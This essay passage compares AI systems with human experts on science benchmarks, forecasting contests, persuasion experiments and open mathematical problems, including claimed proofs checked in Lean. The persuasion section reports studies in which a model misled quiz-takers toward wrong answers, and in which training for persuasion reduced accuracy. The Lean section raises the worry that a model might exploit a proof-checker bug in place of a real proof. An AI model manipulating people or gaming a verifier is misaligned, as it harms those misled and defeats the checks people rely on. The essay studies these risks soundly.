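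The science result is suspicious for the opposite reason, because every model since 2023 scored above the human groups, though nobody would say the 2023 models were better scientists than human scientists. The lab attributes this to breadth of recall. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, people with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. A model has read about the whole field, including much that a chemist with deep knowledge of one area has forgotten.

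### From test scores to expertise

Most of the experts in these comparisons hold PhDs or are working towards them. They are well qualified, but few are among the best in their fields, and they had limited time. At MIT, each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or less than 12 minutes a problem, though such problems can take specialists hours or days. Kevin Wei and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

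A poor human baseline can also understate the models' lead. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not. This selection raised the experts' score to 81.2% and lowered the outsiders' to 22%, which is worse than guessing. OpenAI's experts, who played no part in choosing the questions, scored 69.7%, so the 81.2% baseline is probably too high and the models' lead larger than it looks.

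But some of the experts' mistakes were slips. On the wider set of GPQA questions, experts got 65% right, or 74% if we leave out mistakes they recognised afterwards. A good part of the models' advantage therefore comes from avoiding such slips, as in the chess experiments, and a leading specialist with plenty of time might make few of them.

Selecting questions that models fail also exaggerates how fast models improve. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly one time in five. If it fails once, the question can go into the exam, and the model's recorded score on it is zero. On a second try, the same model would have a 20% chance of answering it correctly without having improved. This could account for some of the first few points gained on Humanity's Last Exam, but not for a rise to 37.5%.

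Models may also have seen the answers. The GPQA questions have been public since 2023, and developers can't be certain they have removed every copy from the training data. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for many of them and has had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI. Training on very similar tasks is harder to rule out, but it isn't cheating in the same sense, since human experts also prepare for exams. A model that excels after such training is good at that kind of task, but its score is a poor guide to how it will do in the rest of the field.

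One reader of the March study objected that models couldn't have passed the average person or the expert, since people at all these levels still had jobs. The lab replied that it had claimed only that real experts scored lower on these tests in limited time, not that models could replace them at work. The reply is fair, and contamination or selection can't easily explain why models keep outscoring experts on tests with different formats, different authors and, in some cases, secret questions. It is no longer plausible that models can't exceed the level of typical experts on short technical questions.

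The forecasts for top performers are less reliable. The March study's interval accounts for uncertainty in the models' progress but not in the top performers' position on the scale. The study's trend line rises by about 0.8 points a year. If the top performers belong one point higher, which two test scores can hardly rule out, the line would reach them about 15 months later, in early 2029. The rate of progress might also change, and Lewis's objection to capability scales applies to this trend line too.

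Better measurements of the best people would help more than better statistics, but they are expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialists' time, and the best specialists are the hardest to hire. Many of the tests also have a limit that more money would not remove. People had to write the answer key, so for nearly every question on Humanity's Last Exam, at least one person can answer it. A model with full marks would beat every individual on the exam as a whole but would only equal the question's author on each question. It would therefore not meet Cunningham's hardest standard, which is to do better than the best person on each question. Tasks such as making a program run faster have no answer key and no highest possible score, so a model can do better than anything its examiners had thought of.

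## Forecasting and persuasion: a predicted limit put to the test

Real events determine the answers to forecasting questions, so scores aren't limited by what an examiner knows, but they may be limited by chance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this especially likely if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

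Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend on speed in this way. They argue that in many other tasks some error is unavoidable because the events are partly random, and that trained people already make little more than this minimum. No conceptual breakthrough could remove this limit, unlike the limits that sceptics of present methods usually describe.

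### How chance limits a forecast

Researchers often score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

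*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The irreducible error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 in this example. Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on the forecaster's skill, and a forecast that is ten percentage points off adds 0.01. If the best human forecasters are usually within ten points of the true chance, no machine can improve on their average score by more than 0.01.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. The person who says 60% gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 independent questions like this one. Many contests between AI and top forecasters have had far fewer questions.

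The argument has a weak point, however, because the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, and 70% of them do happen. More research might show that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. Someone who did that research could expect a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. So a machine that finds out more could beat people who make perfect use of what they know.

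In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that AI's largest advantage is in research. De Neufville is an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Preseen's agent has read election results in Amharic in files from Ethiopia's election board, and has monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

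*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's paper and the main published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason to think people have already reached the limit. The best forecasting accuracy has improved twice since 1980, when an observer might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. First, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who were consistently more accurate than earlier experts. Better ways of combining many people's forecasts then improved on the best individuals. There is also no evolutionary reason to expect human forecasting to be perfect, since natural selection did not reward precise probability estimates.

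This history shows that people used to have room to improve, but not how much room is left. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much left, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. Direct comparisons between AI and top forecasters are more informative than either side's general argument.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every question is about something that has not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't have been in a model's training data. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and are often about one-off events.

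The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that in January 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems, one from Elon Musk's xAI and one from the start-up Cassi, by 0.017 points. A gap of that size is the penalty for being 13 percentage points away from the true chance on every question. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year, so Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that AI would draw level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

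In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that used only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

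Cassi built its system around existing language models and did not need a new principle of learning. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model assesses their reasoning and gives a final probability. xAI's entry in January was even simpler. The company gave its model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts.

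"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the Forecasting Research Institute could not rule out equal accuracy, not that it showed the two were equal. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance 41% of the time. Small samples make such a result more likely even when the difference is real. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

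Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores were two years old, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, and experiments have found that teams outperform individuals. The company also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

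The age of the scores is a serious problem, but the comparison may also favour the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member. So an AI that matches the superforecaster median may well be more accurate than most individual superforecasters, though the complaint applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old scores.

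### Are the forecasters adding anything to the market?

Good Judgment's other complaint was that AI systems might be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench's standard materials include the current price on the source market, which is a forecast: a price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 36%. The institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

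*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using 423,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With that many entries, some will look good by luck, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did reliably better than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

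Each of those two results would be significant by itself. Dominus considers it fair to judge them that way because other people had singled both out before the analysis. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, but the institute had named Cassi's system because it scored well on largely the same questions, so luck could still explain part of its lead. The superforecasters' result is weaker for another reason, since only 57 of their market questions had been resolved.

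The test was also a little stricter than it sounds, because forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while Dominus compared them with the more accurate price on the due date (0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier price). The best entries therefore probably improved on the price they were given by more than the headline result suggests, unless the forecasters looked up the newer one.

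Weaker models did worse than the market price even when they were given it. On market questions, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. With the price, they scored 68.1, but simply repeating it would have scored about 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The human forecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

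The *Financial Times* compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The Fed sets rates only about eight times a year, so the test covered few decisions. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% before a cut improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who is often certain will eventually be badly wrong.

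These results fit the idea that forecasting has a limit not far beyond what a good market achieves. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to beat the market on those questions. But the results don't show that humans set the limit. Cassi's system and the superforecasters appear to have improved on the market by similar amounts, and neither result rules out further improvement.

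### Live contests with professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has run contests that avoid several of these problems. People and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions in the same season. The human team is ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their excellent records. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

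For a yes-or-no question on which the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column illustrates each season's average score by showing the probability the bots would have given to what happened if the Pros had given it 70%.

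| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The bots nearly closed the gap in less than a year. In the spring results, the Pros did better on 64% of 99 questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, found an even smaller lead for the Pros, far too small to distinguish from luck.

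Individual Pros still had an advantage. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Individual and team results can differ because combining forecasts gives more help to the side whose errors cancel out more. Adding weaker bots eventually stopped helping, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best.

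As on ForecastBench, the improvement came from better models and better scaffolds. The ten best-placed independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later models from the same series, and nine used GPT-5.4. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots. In earlier seasons, a bot that simply read a news summary and followed a short set of instructions could finish near the top, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173.

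Metaculus's contests don't fully match Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitical events. Metaculus also asks about things like Tesla's car deliveries and global temperatures. In the spring, the bots scored slightly better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. All the questions were settled within months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade. But the contests are a much closer test than ForecastBench's old scores, because the humans were trained, recently active and able to work together.

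Metaculus also runs a public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who also worked on the AI Futures Project's reply. De Neufville reports that on 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

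Luck has a large effect on these rankings. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. De Neufville compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

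### Trading profits

If AI forecasters were much better than people, we might expect them to make money from markets. The founder of one forecasting start-up told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

The Kalshi profit is more likely to have come from skill than luck. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, though somebody might manage it by luck if enough people tried.

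However, profit is poor evidence of how AI compares with the best forecasters, because a trader only has to beat whoever is on the other side of the bet. Many small markets contain obvious mistakes that a skilled person could find, but the search takes hours and each mistake may be worth only a few thousand dollars, whereas an AI can check hundreds of markets every week. The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others were now competing for the rest.

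Metaculus's Market Pulse competition, which was restricted to finance, is more informative. Preseen's bot came first, ahead of every human. Alexander concludes that the best people and the best bots are too close to rank with confidence, but guesses that bots are slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

### What a plateau would show

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people, so parity is consistent with their prediction. AI systems should catch up with people and then stop improving if people are already near the limit, but should move clearly ahead if people are well short of it.

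The latest Metaculus results are compatible with both possibilities. The bots gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, then only one point by the summer, which could be the start of a plateau. But the summer figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really have been about 6 points better than the other.

A clear plateau could mean either that AI and people have both reached the limit set by chance, or that the bots share a weakness that present methods can't fix. If forecasters with better information or a new kind of AI later did much better, we would know that chance had not set the limit. A plateau well below the Pros would have pointed to a weakness in the AI systems, but the bots have already passed that level.

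If bots kept improving until a bot team led the Pros by 20 points, as the Pros led the bots in 2025, the prediction would clearly be wrong. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. He argues that such a lead should make us expect AI to far exceed human level in other skills too, since forecasting draws on so many abilities.

A small but reliable lead would be harder to judge, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a difference must be to be meaningful. They were also unsure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen). A bot that won only through better calibration would be superhuman as defined here, but they might not count it as a meaningful advance.

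### Persuading people to act against their interests

The argument from chance is less convincing for persuasion. Forecasters are limited by the randomness of events, while persuaders are limited by how far a person can be moved. Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how close skilled persuaders already are to that limit. The AI Futures Project repeats its earlier objection that someone who had known only the people of one village would have been unlikely to predict a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan.

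Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument when they point out that listeners in many tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* describes tests in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord. Neither result shows that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

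Evidence from political debates has the same limitation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate a topic online with either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received basic personal information about the listener, such as age and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from theirs. The human opponents were ordinary participants, and the listeners had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

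Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz. During the quiz, each person chatted with a persuader who argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for being persuasive.

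Quiz-takers followed Claude's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders'. The difference was larger when the persuader argued for a wrong answer. Claude then succeeded about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%. The people Claude misled earned less money, so it got people to act against their financial interest more often than the paid humans did.

This is good evidence that AI can outdo motivated amateurs, and the model tested is now far behind the best models. But it only partly tests the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained humans, and these persuaders had an incentive but no particular expertise. The sums were small, and the quiz-takers didn't know that they were choosing wrong answers. Misleading someone about a fact is easier than persuading them to do something they know will hurt them. Part of the model's advantage may also have come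 from its broad knowledge, which would help it invent plausible reasons in a quiz.

Developers can probably make models more persuasive without a new principle of learning. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the changes that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The study measured changes in political attitudes, so it does not show whether the same training would help a model talk people into harming themselves.

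Short experiments also don't test patience, a possible advantage of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limited patience as a human weakness that makes their prediction hard to state precisely. A model can talk to the same person every day for months, and to millions of other people at the same time. Some critics cite deaths that followed weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The harm in these cases is far more serious than losing a quiz bonus, but without a comparison group, we can't tell what part the chatbot played or whether a human would have had the same influence.

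The most relevant human experts are probably fraudsters, some of whom spend months gaining a victim's trust before asking for the victim's savings. Researchers cannot ethically run a contest between fraudsters and AI with people's savings at stake. But they could use larger sums of the experiment's own money, recruit professional salespeople or negotiators, and tell listeners beforehand what they stand to lose. This would test the prediction much more directly than a quiz against amateurs.

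## Open problems solved in mathematics, computer science and cryptography

Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. An open problem is one nobody has solved, so a system that solves it can't have memorised the solution, as it could with an exam question. The system has also met Cunningham's hardest standard on that problem, which is to beat the best person.

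The strength of this evidence depends on who had already tried to solve the problem and how hard they had tried. Leading mathematicians have worked on some open problems for generations without success, while other problems were posed at the end of a recent paper that few people have read. Occasionally a problem has already been solved and specialists have overlooked the solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of these problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about.

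### From the Olympiad to research problems

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into formal code for AlphaProof, but the new models read the questions and wrote their proofs in English. However, Olympiad problems have known answers, and the best school students solve them in a few hours.

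Lean's list of milestones for April 2026 includes a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which OpenAI found with GPT-5.5. Ramsey numbers give the size a network must reach before a certain pattern has to appear in it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

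According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers said that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Specialists could have used the same mathematics, but none had found the counterexample.

By September, attention had moved to whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that some measure of the motion becomes infinite after a finite time. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction within the fluid, this question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction.

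Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to help prove that blowup can happen in the Euler equations if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026), a UCLA professor and Fields medalist, explained the method on Mastodon. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple in one place. The larger motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the next stage adds a finer ripple for the first one to amplify. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time.

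Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that this strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that the proof builds on their earlier work. They had made the strategy work for similar equations, but only with a less smooth force.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed. Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

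The result also exposed a weakness in how people check AI proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written one. A correct Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof follows one of the routes experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. In both of Alpöge and Buckmaster's results, AI helped complete a plan that specialists already thought promising.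 That takes less originality than finding a new plan, but the specialists had not managed to complete it themselves.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

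The October release is the best evidence that AI can do research mathematics without an expert guiding it, since people contributed little to most of the results beyond choosing the problem. However, a model can work on a single prompt for hours, using a lot of computation and abandoning many approaches along the way.

The 9% is harder to compare with what the best experts could do. Specialists score zero on open problems by definition, so the comparison is unfair to them. Suppose AI and specialists each have a 10% chance of solving any problem they seriously attempt. The specialists go first, solve 100 of 1,000 problems and publish the answers. The AI then solves 90 of the 900 still open, so it appears far ahead even though the two are equally good. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite bias, because its organisers kept only questions that models had failed.

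This bias matters less for famous problems. If 50 specialists each had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, all of them would fail only about 0.5% of the time. A problem that is still open after that many serious attempts is probably much harder than a 10% chance implies, so solving it is much stronger evidence of superhuman ability.

The October papers may also contain more errors than the three withdrawals suggest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena Project, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Torres notes that in mid-November, nobody had yet run the tests Buzzard recommends on many of OpenAI's results.

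### Matrix multiplication, class groups and elliptic curves

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* multiplies the number of operations by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this factor to seven, which lowered the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers.

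On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper adds a proof that no possible method can do better. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

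A model that only repeated the most common expert opinion would probably have answered 2. This model contradicted what many specialists expected and proved its answer correct, so it did much more than combine their views or remove their careless mistakes.

The newest result is in number theory. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Objects called class groups measure how badly the rule fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should occur.

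Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture on 2 December. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026), a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, and a computer checked the main theorems. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, so the result is better evidence of what AI agents can do with an expert than of what they can do alone.

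Many secure internet connections use cryptography based on standard elliptic curves, which the US authorities generated from unexplained "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human searchers tried to find the source of the seeds by following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase.

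*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the real source of the curves' seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. It is better evidence of speed and persistence than of deeper insight, because the search required good detective work but no new mathematics, and the humans had been following a false lead.

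### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous open problem in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one, however, came as Lean code that anyone could check.

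The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have two coordinates, like points on a plane. The hypothesis says that, apart from a well-understood set, all the inputs at which the function equals zero lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A known formula closely approximates the number of primes up to *x*, and each zero adds a wave to its error. For a zero with first coordinate β, the wave's height grows roughly like *x* to the power β. At *x* = 10²⁰, that is about 10¹⁰ if β is 0.5 and about 10¹², a hundred times as much, if β is 0.6.

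*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes exceed their expected values by at most about *x* to the power 1/2 + *δ*, where *δ* can be as small as we like. This bound holds for every *x* between *Y* and *Y* to the power 3/2, for certain arbitrarily large values of *Y*.

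The second step uses this ceiling to rule out any zero to the right of the line, because such a zero would produce a wave that eventually rose above the ceiling. The first step gives no lower limit, but none is needed, because a wave that falls too low also rises too high. The third step rules out zeros to the left of the line, because zeros off the line are known to come in mirror-image pairs, with one on each side.

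Mathematicians already understood the second and third steps well, but the way the first step obtains its upper bound is new. Alpöge traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation could not have too many solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that had a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions.

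A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, which made Stepanov's method hard to transfer to them. The new proof instead uses operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves roughly the same purpose as one repeated zero. The proof uses a chain of about √*x* lifts, or about ten billion when *x* = 10²⁰.

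Mathematicians had long known about theta lifts, but according to Alpöge, using a chain this long was Claude's idea. Controlling such a chain takes a great deal of other mathematics. Torres reports a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Any short explanation is provisional, because no human yet understands the whole proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems. The guide reduces the ceiling to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. Experts could understand little of Alpöge's own sketch, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

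#### How much Alpöge contributed

Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He says he combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding combination in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he admits he had not mastered much of the mathematics in the final argument. Quanta Magazine considers his expertise to have been necessary, unlike the human contribution to other recent AI results.

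The proof is evidence about how AI compares with the best experts, even though it does not establish that Claude could have solved the problem alone. Many of those experts had worked on the problem for decades with help from other humans and ordinary computers, but they lacked a collaborator that could handle more of number theory than any one person knows.

A recent human attempt suggests how hard the problem is. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

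#### How mathematicians checked the proof

Within a day of the release, other mathematicians had confirmed that the Lean proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, including these three. First, the formal statement has to express the hypothesis correctly. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already examined. Second, the code has to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the code has to prove that same statement, without altered definitions. Two programs compared the statements and found them identical.

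The fourth check concerns Lean itself, which relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject each step. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and people began to worry that an AI asked for a proof might exploit one instead. Breitner has never seen a model do this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result. His checker and several others all accepted the Riemann proof. Rubinstein reports that one of them checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems.

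The first version of the proof code had about 17 million lines, seven times as many as Mathlib. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only 6.6% of it belonged to the final argument, while the rest built the mathematical tools. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove no more than about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

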